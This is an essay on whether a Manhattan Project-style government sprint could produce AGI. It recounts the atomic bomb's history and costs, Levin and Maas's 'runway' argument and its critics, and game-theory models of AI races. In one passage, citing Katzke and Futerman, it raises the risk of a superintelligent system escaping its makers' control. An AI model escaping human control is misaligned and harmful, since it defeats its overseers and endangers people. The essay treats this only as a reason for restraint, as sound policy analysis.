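# A Manhattan Project for AI: what would count as one, and how many breakthroughs stand in the way

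## What was known when the Manhattan Project began

The Manhattan Project was the United States programme that built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to 1946 and took three years to go from theory and laboratory measurements to a working weapon. Its name is now shorthand for any government crash programme, and writers on artificial intelligence use it to ask whether a large enough effort could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI means AI at least as capable as humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task.

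If the remaining work is engineering, money and people can speed it up. If it requires a breakthrough, meaning a new idea that makes possible something known methods could not achieve, nobody can be sure that a larger budget will bring the idea sooner. The clearest example of AI progress without a breakthrough is scaling, in which developers improve a model by using more compute, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips.

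The atomic bomb is the usual comparison for such hopes, so it matters what physicists knew and what they still had to find out when the large funding commitments came during 1942.

| Date | Step | Kind of step | Before or after the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Neutron | Discovery | Before |
| 1933 | Idea of a neutron chain reaction | Discovery (theory) | Before |
| December 1938 | Fission of uranium | Discovery | Before |
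| March 1940 | Frisch–Peierls estimate of the critical mass | Calculation | Before |
| 1940–41 | Plutonium | Discovery | Before |
| July 1941 | MAUD report | Feasibility study | Before |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt's go-ahead | Political decision | First commitment |
| September 1942 | Groves's appointment | Organisation | Start of heavy spending |
| December 1942 | First reactor | Experimental proof of a known principle | One day after the order to build plutonium plants |
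| 1943–45 | Uranium and plutonium factories | Engineering | After |
| July 1944 | Failure of the plutonium gun | Discovery (unwelcome) | After |
| 1944–45 | Working implosion design | Invention and engineering | After |
| July 1945 | Trinity test | Test | After |

### From the neutron to a bomb on paper

James Chadwick identified the neutron at Cambridge in 1932. Atomic nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge, so neutrons were much better projectiles than the protons physicists had been firing at atoms. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's history of the programme, puts the rate of direct hits with charged particles at about one in a million. Few people yet drew practical conclusions. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", and Einstein and Niels Bohr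 were hardly more encouraging.

In the same year Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in Britain, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off more than one, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the number of reactions would grow exponentially. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the only other person to have the idea before 1939 was the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Neither man knew of a nucleus that would sustain such a reaction.

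Uranium was that nucleus, but physicists had evidence that it could be split for four years without recognising it. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy split uranium in 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons, but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks, and Frisch named the process fission.

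Fission had taken years to discover, but physicists saw its main consequence, the chain reaction, within days. By Ord's account, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week of one another. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, two isotopes (forms of the same element) that differ in their number of neutrons. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that uranium-235 was the one that fissioned with slow neutrons. But a chain reaction running on slow neutrons would heat the metal and blow it apart before much of it had fissioned, so a bomb needed a reaction that ran on fast neutrons. The American programme overlooked this for two years, until British colleagues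 pointed it out.

Frisch had by then moved to Birmingham, where he and Rudolf Peierls estimated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain a fast reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. Frisch and Peierls (1940) set out their reasoning in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. If there are n nuclei in each cubic centimetre, and each presents a target area σ (the fission cross-section), a neutron travels on average λ = 1/(nσ) before it causes a fission. They took σ to be 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns), which gives λ = 2.6 cm. They found a critical radius of 0.8λ, about 2.1 cm, and a metal sphere of that radius weighs roughly 600 grams. They thought 1 kg a suitable size for a bomb, and estimated that the explosion would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite.

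The Frisch-Peierls estimate was too low by a factor of about 75. The modern value for a bare sphere is 46 kg, according to Mark Chadwick (2021) in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. Frisch and Peierls used a cross-section of 10 barns, which Pearson (2024) describes as a conjecture in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*. The best value today is 1.2 barns. The critical radius varies as 1/σ and the mass therefore varies as 1/σ³, so an eightfold error in the cross-section could have made the estimate several hundred times too low. Frisch and Peierls also ignored scattering, which keeps some neutrons inside the sphere, and this partly offset the error.

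*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) reworks Frisch and Peierls's calculation and finds their analysis fundamentally sound, despite the wrong cross-section. The British government took the analysis seriously enough to set up a secret group, the MAUD Committee, to examine whether a bomb was feasible. James Chadwick, who became the committee's leading experimenter, suspected the error at once. He remembered a 1939 American measurement that implied a cross-section of only about 0.4 barns. He thought that figure was probably too low, and began a programme to measure the cross-section at Liverpool's cyclotron, a particle accelerator.

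Meanwhile a second possible bomb material had appeared. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into neptunium and then, after a few days, into plutonium. In 1940, theorists in the United States, Britain and Germany predicted that the new element would fission as uranium-235 does. Glenn Seaborg and colleagues at Berkeley produced and identified it between December 1940 and February 1941, and Seaborg had shown by May that it was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission. Plutonium was especially attractive because ordinary chemical processes can extract it from uranium, whereas the two uranium isotopes are chemically identical and can be separated only by the tiny difference in their weight.

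### The estimates of 1941 and the commitment of 1942

None of this persuaded the US government at first. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported in May 1941 that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and discussed it only in terms of slow neutrons. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the government's chief scientific advisers, thought physicists would be more useful working on radar. That changed in July, when the Americans received the MAUD Committee's draft report, which estimated the critical mass at 10 kg and the time needed to build a bomb at about two years.

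A new Academy committee under Arthur Compton checked the British work and reported on 6 November 1941. It agreed that a bomb was possible and estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kg of uranium-235. This fifty-fold range mattered because the cost of the programme depended on how much uranium-235 the factories would have to separate. A single laboratory instrument using the methods of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The committee nonetheless thought the separation would cost $50–100 million.

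Scientists were far surer that a bomb would work in principle than of how much material it would need. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two visiting American scientists that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction. The British were right about this but greatly underestimated the work involved. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (2013), calls it ironic that the Americans had correctly thought a bomb would be extremely hard to make, but committed themselves after reading a report that underestimated the difficulty. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, first estimated the cost at $400 million, about a fifth of what the project eventually spent.

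Roosevelt committed to the project in stages. In October 1941 he told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what price, but not to start production. On 19 January 1942 he returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK". The country was now at war, and its scientists mistakenly feared that Germany was ahead. In May the scientific leaders considered four ways of making bomb material, could not tell which was best, and recommended pushing all four towards production. The Army took over construction that summer, and on 17 September it chose Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, to lead the project. Ord dates the major commitment from that month. The programme had spent about $15 million in the three years before it, and spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

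Groves began building before the physics was settled. In November 1942 he and his committees cancelled one of the four methods, the centrifuge, and took the other three straight to full scale without the usual pilot plants. One of the three was the reactor, or "pile", in which a controlled chain reaction would turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Nobody had yet made one work. DuPont, the chemical company Groves wanted as builder, told him that mass-producing plutonium by 1945 might be possible but the chances were low. On 1 December he instructed the firm to begin design and construction anyway. The next afternoon Fermi's pile of graphite and uranium, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at half a watt. Roosevelt gave final approval on 28 December to a plan with $500 million of itemised costs.

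The Chicago pile tested a known principle, and Fermi's calculations had already given good reason to expect success. It still depended on small insights that other countries lacked. Neutrons released by fission must slow down before they will readily split more uranium-235, so a reactor contains a moderator, such as graphite, to slow them. In July 1939 Szilard had worked out that lumps of uranium should sit in a regular lattice inside the graphite. Soviet physicists considered only an even mixture, and wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. The Germans tested graphite, got poor results and gave it up. The graphite contained boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. American chemists and physicists had traced the same poor results to boron and had manufacturers remove it. Both mistakes lasted for years. Someone listing the steps in 1940 would probably have classed the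 lattice and the purer graphite as engineering.

### What the project found out after the money arrived

The largest part of the remaining work was industrial, and Gosling describes it as a long run of breakdowns. The uranium enrichment plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The electromagnetic plant's first magnets shorted out because of rust and sediment in their cooling oil. The gaseous diffusion plant was well under construction before anyone could manufacture the barrier it depended on, a corrosion-resistant membrane with millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch. Late in the war, the engineers realised that each process worked best at a different level of enrichment, and ran them in series. Physicists knew the basic principle of each method before 1942, but the builders still lacked machines that worked reliably at enormous scale.

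The centrifuge is an example of what teams can miss in such haste. After the war, small teams made it work with engineering techniques that already existed, and it became roughly fifty times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only tinkered with it.

Measurement continued during construction, and estimates of the material needed for a bomb kept rising. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer's group of theorists at Berkeley doubled the estimate. In July 1943 Oppenheimer, by then director of the new bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as earlier estimated, and Groves doubled the size of the electromagnetic plant. Mark Chadwick finds that the uncertainty in the basic nuclear data, often above 25–50% at the start, had mostly fallen below 5–10% by 1945. Plutonium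 was the greater gamble because, when Los Alamos opened in spring 1943, months after Roosevelt had authorised full-scale plutonium plants, no one had yet established that it gives off neutrons when it fissions, which a chain reaction requires. It does, and it gives off more of them than uranium does.

Other surprises came from the plants. In September 1944 the first production reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started up, ran for a few hours, then gradually lost power and shut down. It restarted the next day and shut down again. The cause was xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbed too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue. DuPont's engineers had insisted on building many spare fuel tubes into the reactor, over the objections of some scientists, and filling these kept the reaction going despite the xenon. Without the spare tubes, the project might not have produced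 its plutonium in time for the war.

The most serious surprise was that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium. The planners had intended to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium. An explosive charge would fire one piece of the material into another, and together the two would exceed the critical mass. This looked by far the surest design, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the Trinity test. But some of the plutonium left in a reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons. These would set off the reaction while the two pieces were still approaching each other, and the bomb would melt instead of exploding. Seaborg had warned of the effect. Emilio Segrè's measurements in the spring of 1944 showed that it was real and large, and on 17 July Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun. Brown and Borovina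 (2021), in *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System*, trace the samples that showed the effect to Hanford. Gosling traces them to the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which fits the dates better, since Hanford had no reactor running until September.

The alternative was implosion, which meant surrounding a ball of plutonium with high explosive and squeezing it, within microseconds, until it was dense enough to become critical. Richard Tolman, Groves's chief technical adviser, had proposed the idea as early as 1942, and Seth Neddermeyer led a small group working on it at Los Alamos, but few of their colleagues took much interest. An explosion spreads outwards, and the designers needed many explosions to merge into a single wave travelling inwards, the same on every side and at the same instant. Their solution was the explosive lens, a charge shaped to bend a blast wave much as glass bends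 light. As late as the spring of 1944, Brown and Borovina observe, the designers still knew little about how to make the blast converge, how to time it or how plutonium would behave as its density changed. They also had almost no plutonium to test.

Implosion comes closest to a breakthrough made during the project and with its funding. Gosling writes that after July 1944 the plutonium from Hanford would have no place in wartime plans without a "breakthrough" in implosion. Ord doubts that it would have come in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. Still, the basic idea was already two years old by July 1944, and the laboratory could fall back on the uranium gun, which needed no new idea of this kind.

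On 16 July 1945 the plutonium implosion device in the Trinity test exploded with the force of about 18.6 kilotons of TNT. A few months earlier the laboratory's theorists had hoped for about 5 kilotons. The United States dropped the uranium gun-type bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August without a full test because its designers were confident it would work, and dropped a second plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

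### What it cost, and where the money went

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion over five fiscal years, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year, the project took 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) and 1% of federal spending. The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars over fourteen years. At its peak, it also took 0.4% of GDP, but 2.2% of federal spending.

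Ord stops counting in August 1945 and gets a total of $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Such conversions depend heavily on the method, as the gap between the two modern figures shows, so the share of GDP, on which both sources agree, is the safer comparison. The Congressional Research Service says spending peaked in 1946, while Ord says 1944. The earlier date seems better, because Ord's monthly figures put about half of his total in 1944, and Gosling has the project spending $100 million a month by the middle of that year. By Ord's reckoning, the bomb cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

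At its height in June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand in the United States. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Most of them built or ran factories. Oak Ridge received 60% of the money, the plutonium works at Hanford 20%, and Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, 4%. Another 4% went to other research and development. About two thirds of all the spending went on construction.

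These shares do not measure difficulty, because, as Ord points out, insight costs little but is hard to obtain. He separates work that needs insight, where a few very able people can make sudden progress, from "grind", which advances steadily with money and labour. He cites an estimate of between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists on the whole project. The United States could not have found many more at any price, since radar and other wartime work also needed scientists, and some of those available were refugees whom Hitler had driven out of Europe.

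### What the project had at the start

The Manhattan Project began with its main principle established but without a complete design, and with several serious problems unsolved or unforeseen. Groves could tolerate these gaps partly because he funded several routes at once. When the plutonium gun failed, there was still a uranium gun, and when one enrichment plant fell behind, another could feed it. Ord suggests that ignorance may also have helped. Had the project's leaders known at the outset how hard a plutonium bomb would be, they might well have dropped plutonium, which in the end cost about a third as much as uranium and produced more bombs.

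The same money would have been much less useful in 1934. Szilard had thought of the chain reaction by then, and Fermi had split uranium without knowing it. A government that wanted a bomb could have built bigger accelerators and hired more physicists, and perhaps one of them would have looked harder at the chemistry of Fermi's products. But nobody would have known to recommend that experiment, and the physicists best placed to advise the government thought a bomb was a remote prospect. By the end of 1941, physicists could say what material to use and how the bomb would work, and they could give a range for how much of the material it would need, although the top of the range was fifty times the bottom.

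## When money can buy the remaining steps: the argument of Levin and Maas

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked whether AGI research would reach the stage that nuclear physics had reached by 1942, how anyone could tell, and what governments would do once they believed it had. John-Clark Levin was then a politics researcher at Cambridge and Matthijs Maas a legal scholar at Copenhagen. OpenAI had recently announced GPT-3, a model that writes text, after spending an estimated $12 million on computing to train it.

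### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas begin with the atomic bomb. If the US government had spent 0.4% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, or 4%, or even 40%, it would probably still not have had a working weapon by 1935. Fission was not discovered until 1938, so nobody in 1932 could have divided the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes, working the metal and shaping the explosives, and officials with unlimited money would not have known where to spend it.

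Levin and Maas borrow the term "surface area" from Abram Demski's guide for AI safety researchers to describe how easily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of abstract insights from a few exceptional people, each insight depending on the one before, so hiring thousands more researchers will not help much. A problem with a large surface area consists of well-defined pieces, so money buys progress. They think the surface area of AGI has grown over time. Before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, nobody had formulated the problem. The surface area would be largest once all the scientific questions had been answered and the only work left was to build a machine, feed it data or reassign existing computers.

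A simple example, not one of their own, shows how much the time saved depends on whether the work can be divided. Suppose ten years of work remain at current spending and a government raises spending tenfold. Some of the work divides perfectly, so ten times the money finishes it in a tenth of the time, while the rest goes no faster at any price. If 80% of the work divides, the indivisible part takes two years and the rest 0.8, for a total of 2.8 years. If only 20% divides, the total is 8.2 years. Raising spending a hundredfold would bring these totals down only to about 2.1 and 8.0 years. Real projects are messier, since large teams lose time to coordination and extra money may also bring an insight sooner by paying more people to look for it.

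The runway is the stage at which researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and formulated the remaining questions well enough for a massively funded engineering project to finish the job. A sprint project is an attempt to do that remaining work in a few years. Levin and Maas would count an effort that shortened a path of a decade or more to about 3.5 years, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in Apollo. Under the illustration's assumptions, finishing in 3.5 years requires about 72% of the work to be divisible, but finishing in eight requires only about 22%. Their definition therefore includes problems that more money would speed up only slightly.

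For Levin and Maas, the essential features of a sprint are strategic urgency and massive funding, on the scale of the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP. They do not expect it to look like Los Alamos. Computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics experiments, so the work could go on in many places, and a government could secretly support private firms instead of building its own laboratory.

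Levin and Maas's own example shows that a runway can include sub-problems that nobody has foreseen. They name explosive lenses among the sub-problems that engineers had to solve, but a list drawn up in 1942 would probably have left them out, because Los Alamos came to depend on implosion only when the plutonium gun failed. They accept that no road map is free of uncertainty.

### Three scenarios

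Levin and Maas thought it most likely that a runway to AGI existed but that the field had not reached it. In that case, enlarging the systems of 2020 would not produce general intelligence. The human mind might rely on undiscovered basic operations, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued, or researchers might have misunderstood something essential about intelligence. Decades of steady work could solve such problems, but no government yet had a plan its engineers could carry out.

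Levin and Maas also suggested that the field might already be on the runway without recognising it, because scaling might be enough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, had argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods which exploit growing computing power win out over methods that rely on human expertise. If so, GPT-3 might fall short of human performance simply because it was too small, and adding orders of magnitude more parameters, data and compute would produce AGI, "whether this would come at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12". The United States or China could then have reached AGI well before OpenAI by spending aggressively. Either they had not noticed the opportunity, or at least one had noticed and begun in secret.

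The remaining possibility was that no runway would ever appear. The last missing piece might be a single discovery in mathematics, neuroscience or computer science that cost almost nothing to apply and suddenly made AGI possible with existing machines and programs. AI would improve at its usual rate until the discovery. Manhattan-sized spending before then would not have been much use, because no one would have known what to spend it on.

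Levin and Maas reject this last scenario as unlikely because the closest precedents all took large-scale engineering: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the LIGO gravitational-wave detector and the Large Hadron Collider. The argument is weak because they chose these precedents from a list of megaprojects, which need large-scale engineering by definition. A better test would be how often a long-sought technology has come from one cheap idea. They also concede that nobody could rule the scenario out beforehand, because only the sudden appearance of AGI would prove it.

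Levin and Maas inferred from the behaviour of the people who knew the field best that it was not yet on the runway. Almost no leading laboratory or researcher claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that its methods would scale all the way. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. The largest exception was Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, $1 billion over several years. There were also no credible rumours of a secret state programme, and Levin and Maas would have expected some in so open a field if one existed. They admitted that everyone might be overlooking the runway, but thought it simpler to suppose that it was not there.

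The evidence about money was good for 2020 but soon went out of date. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American policy institute RAND, cited a projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment.

### The case that AI is not like the bomb

In August 2019, a year before Levin and Maas, the historian of physics Joseph Martin and the philosopher of science Marta Halina objected to the whole comparison in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They complained that people who invoke the Manhattan Project borrow the authority of a famous success without checking whether the conditions for that success are present.

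They found five differences.

- **The science came first.** The project drew on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, in animals or in machines.
- **The problem was narrow.** Its builders had to bring enough of the right atoms together fast enough, and after the Trinity test they all knew they had succeeded. Researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI. Narrow goals such as winning at chess have clear criteria, but then there are many separate projects and no single one to compare with the bomb.
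- **The experts were in one place.** Refugees from Europe joined a rising generation of American physicists, and the war effort could direct nearly all of them to one task. AI researchers work for rival firms with different aims.
- **The money was exceptional.** Only a wealthy state could pay for such a project, and probably only in wartime. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after its cost had reached $12 billion, and in 2019 the largest national AI strategies came to less than $2 billion.
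- **The fear was immediate.** The scientists believed they were racing Hitler.

Martin and Halina accepted only one similarity between AI and the atomic bomb, a political one. Both technologies promise military power, and the people who build them seldom decide how they are used. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists at Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon against Japan, and the government used it anyway. Martin and Halina thought the electricity grid was a better comparison for AI. The grid began in private hands amid disputes over who should control it, grew piecemeal, needed regulation before it could work on a large scale, and changed life gradually.

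Levin and Maas cite the essay and agree that the basic science of AGI was much less mature than nuclear physics had been on the eve of the Manhattan Project. They reply that "these disanalogies need not remain true forever". This is a fair answer to the points about the science and the clarity of the goal, since research might change both. The differences in money and fear could also disappear, because governments that believed AGI was close would probably be afraid and provide the money. Levin and Maas deny that a sprint requires gathering the experts in one place.

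Martin and Halina also overstate how much was settled in 1942. They write that the project had to do very little nuclear physics. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* likewise dates the essentials of the theory to the summer of that year and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that the work was mostly engineering. But physicists still had to learn basic facts about plutonium after Roosevelt had approved the plants to make it. The bomb project therefore began with less settled science than they suggest. By that precedent, AGI researchers might need to settle the main principle before a crash programme could work, but not every other scientific question.

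The grid objection is harder to answer. If AI grows more capable by degrees, across many firms and many uses, there may be no date on which a government learns that a sprint has become possible. The sudden change that Levin and Maas fear requires something like a threshold.

### Six signals

Levin and Maas propose six kinds of evidence that the surface area of AGI has grown large enough for a sprint. The right-hand column below applies them to the atomic bomb at the time of the commitment, a comparison Levin and Maas do not make.

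| Signal | What it would mean for AGI | The atomic bomb around 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Defined tasks that, once solved separately, would add up to AGI, and a goal as clear as setting off a bomb | Mostly present, but without implosion as a main route |
| Known production function | A tested rule for how performance rises with training time, data and compute | Poor: estimates of the uranium needed ran from 2 to 100 kg |
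| Capital intensity | Progress that depends on things money reliably buys, such as hardware, more than on researchers' discoveries | High: about two thirds of spending went on construction |
| Parallelism | Several independent approaches to each likely bottleneck | Strong: four methods of making bomb material |
| Feedback speed | Quick tests, so that teams can try something, fail and try again | Slow: almost no plutonium to experiment on until 1944 |
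| Behaviour of key actors | Sudden changes in funding, secrecy or policy by laboratories and governments that know more than outsiders | Growing secrecy and a steep rise in spending |

The production function matters because a government could use it to decide how to divide its budget between, say, chips, data and better algorithms. Capital intensity matters because doubling the number of researchers with doctorates will not double the number of theoretical advances. Feedback can also limit progress. If a machine had to learn by acting in the physical world in real time, no amount of money could make it learn faster.

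Levin and Maas suggest using the behaviour of scientists and laboratories as indirect evidence. If scientists at top laboratories admit that they would not know how to spend a vastly larger budget, the surface area is probably still small. If a laboratory suddenly seeks and attracts much more money, it has probably found a use for it. But investors and officials follow one another, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, and they can all be wrong. Levin and Maas note that the US defence research agency DARPA wrongly judged that it was on the runway when it launched its Strategic Computing programme in the 1980s. They argue that even if states made ten attempts and only the tenth came at the right time, the possibility would still have been worth taking seriously.

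The bomb project met some of these criteria but not others. Its builders did not know how much material they needed and could test very little, but they succeeded. Anyone who waits for all six signals may therefore wait too long. Levin and Maas give no weights or cut-off values, and they explain in a footnote that if the criteria were fully concrete, everyone would already know how close the runway was. They wanted AGI theorists, managers of past megaprojects and policymakers to work out better measures together before any government had to decide in a hurry, which explains the paper's title.

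### Why a "yes" could start a race

Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that governments had little to lose by cooperating on AI. Signing up to principles won good publicity and eased competition. A state that broke ranks would make only modest short-term gains, such as better tools for cyberwarfare, while AGI remained distant and uncertain. Levin and Maas warn that this ease of cooperation may give specialists in AI governance a false sense of security. Restraint lasts only while each government believes that no amount of money would let it sprint to AGI.

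A few theoretical advances could suddenly change that answer to yes. Governments would then face what Levin and Maas call a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would have been better off cooperating. Here, defecting means sprinting. Each government would want the prize and would reason that if it could sprint, so could its rival. It would start at once to avoid coming second, even if it was not sure that the runway had arrived. Governments with no wish to dominate anyone would face the same pressure.

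### What governments would have to believe

They assert this dilemma without deriving it. Abraham and colleagues work out when it holds. In their model, two evenly matched countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gains A, and the other gains B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of catastrophe. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating while the rival keeps to the baseline therefore raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and its expected gain by (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c.

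If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both accelerate and one in which both stay at the baseline. Both countries prefer the baseline, and each will keep to it if it trusts the other to do the same.

In this model, the runway affects x. When money cannot speed up the next idea, accelerating barely changes who wins, so x stays close to one half and there is little temptation to break away. Once money can buy progress, x falls. If, to use invented numbers, winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40, the gain from breaking away is 3 when x is 0.45 and 24 when x is 0.1. It can never exceed 30, however short the runway. Two governments that both rated the harm of a catastrophe above 30 would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Levin and Maas are right that the runway increases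 the temptation to break away, but that temptation is limited, and fear of a disaster can outweigh it.

The term "one-off" also matters because players who repeat a game without a known end can deter each other from defecting by threatening to retaliate later. AGI weakens that threat because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues model a race over many rounds, in which the payoffs from AGI are weighted in proportion to (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that a round passes without anyone reaching it. If p is 95%, the weight is about 0.05. If a runway cuts p to 50%, the weight rises to 1, nineteen times as much, and the ordinary returns from cautious development count for far less by comparison.

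Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing makes sense to a government only if it believes the winner will gain a decisive military advantage, which would take a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The government must also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence because AGI by itself might spread gradually through several economies and leave the leading powers roughly equal. Levin and Maas's argument that AGI could lead to geopolitical dominance relies partly on the possibility that AGI might quickly improve itself into superintelligence. A government that doubted this would have less reason to sprint.

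Katzke and Futerman then argue that these beliefs are reasons not to race. A nuclear power that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has good reason to attack the rival's data centres before the work is finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. If they kept control of it, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own constitution. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

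Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one half. Because one in nine is so low, they argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. They also give a less encouraging example, of a government close to building superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of what it builds and a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence if it does not, and since it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds.

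The answer also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. According to the 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, if its rival has paused, a government gains by building only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. This threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is ninety-nine times W. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

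*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It defines each state's payoff as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival carries on must lose, and everyone races. Leaving catastrophe out of this formula assumes that leaders will treat defeat as an immediate threat and loss of control as a later one. That may well be true of many leaders, but the dilemma comes from this assumption and not from the technology.

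One part of Levin and Maas's argument holds in nearly all these models. Even if both sides would prefer restraint, each will usually race if it is convinced that the other is racing, so the thought "if we can sprint, so can they" is dangerous whether or not the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The remedy depends on the game, however, because reassurance can work in a trust dilemma. There may be room for reassurance at present. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and warn the United States against provoking it.

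People who want an agreement disagree about how much checking it would need. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A*, about a proposed joint US–Chinese regime, suggests that China might agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but insists that the terms must hold even if each side expects the other to cheat. Katzke and Futerman are less worried about cheating, partly because a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide from satellites. Levin and Maas imagine a sprint scattered geographically and hidden inside private firms, which would be much harder to see. Katzke and Futerman concede that training spread over many sites would weaken their case.

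### Whether a shared measure would warn or provoke

Levin and Maas wanted a public measure of how close the field was to the runway. It would warn others in time to take precautions and help democracies judge whether an authoritarian rival had secretly begun a sprint. They recognised that it might also be an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading, since governments could use it to decide when to start. They thought the benefit outweighed this risk, because it was better for everyone to ask the question openly than for governments to look for the answer in private.

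Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, offer a way to test that. In their model, each of two states divides its effort between speed and safety, and the winner's choice determines the risk of a disaster that harms both. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. When extra speed is unlikely to secure victory, a state has little reason to neglect safety, so risk generally rises with decisiveness. Decisiveness is close to what Levin and Maas mean by the runway, where effort reliably leads to success.

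When states know each other's capabilities, rivals that are far apart can relax, but rivals that are close cut back on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy until the race becomes highly decisive, after which it is more dangerous. A published measure would therefore do the most good while the runway was still far off. Once the field was on the runway, rivals would learn from the measure that effort now brings results.

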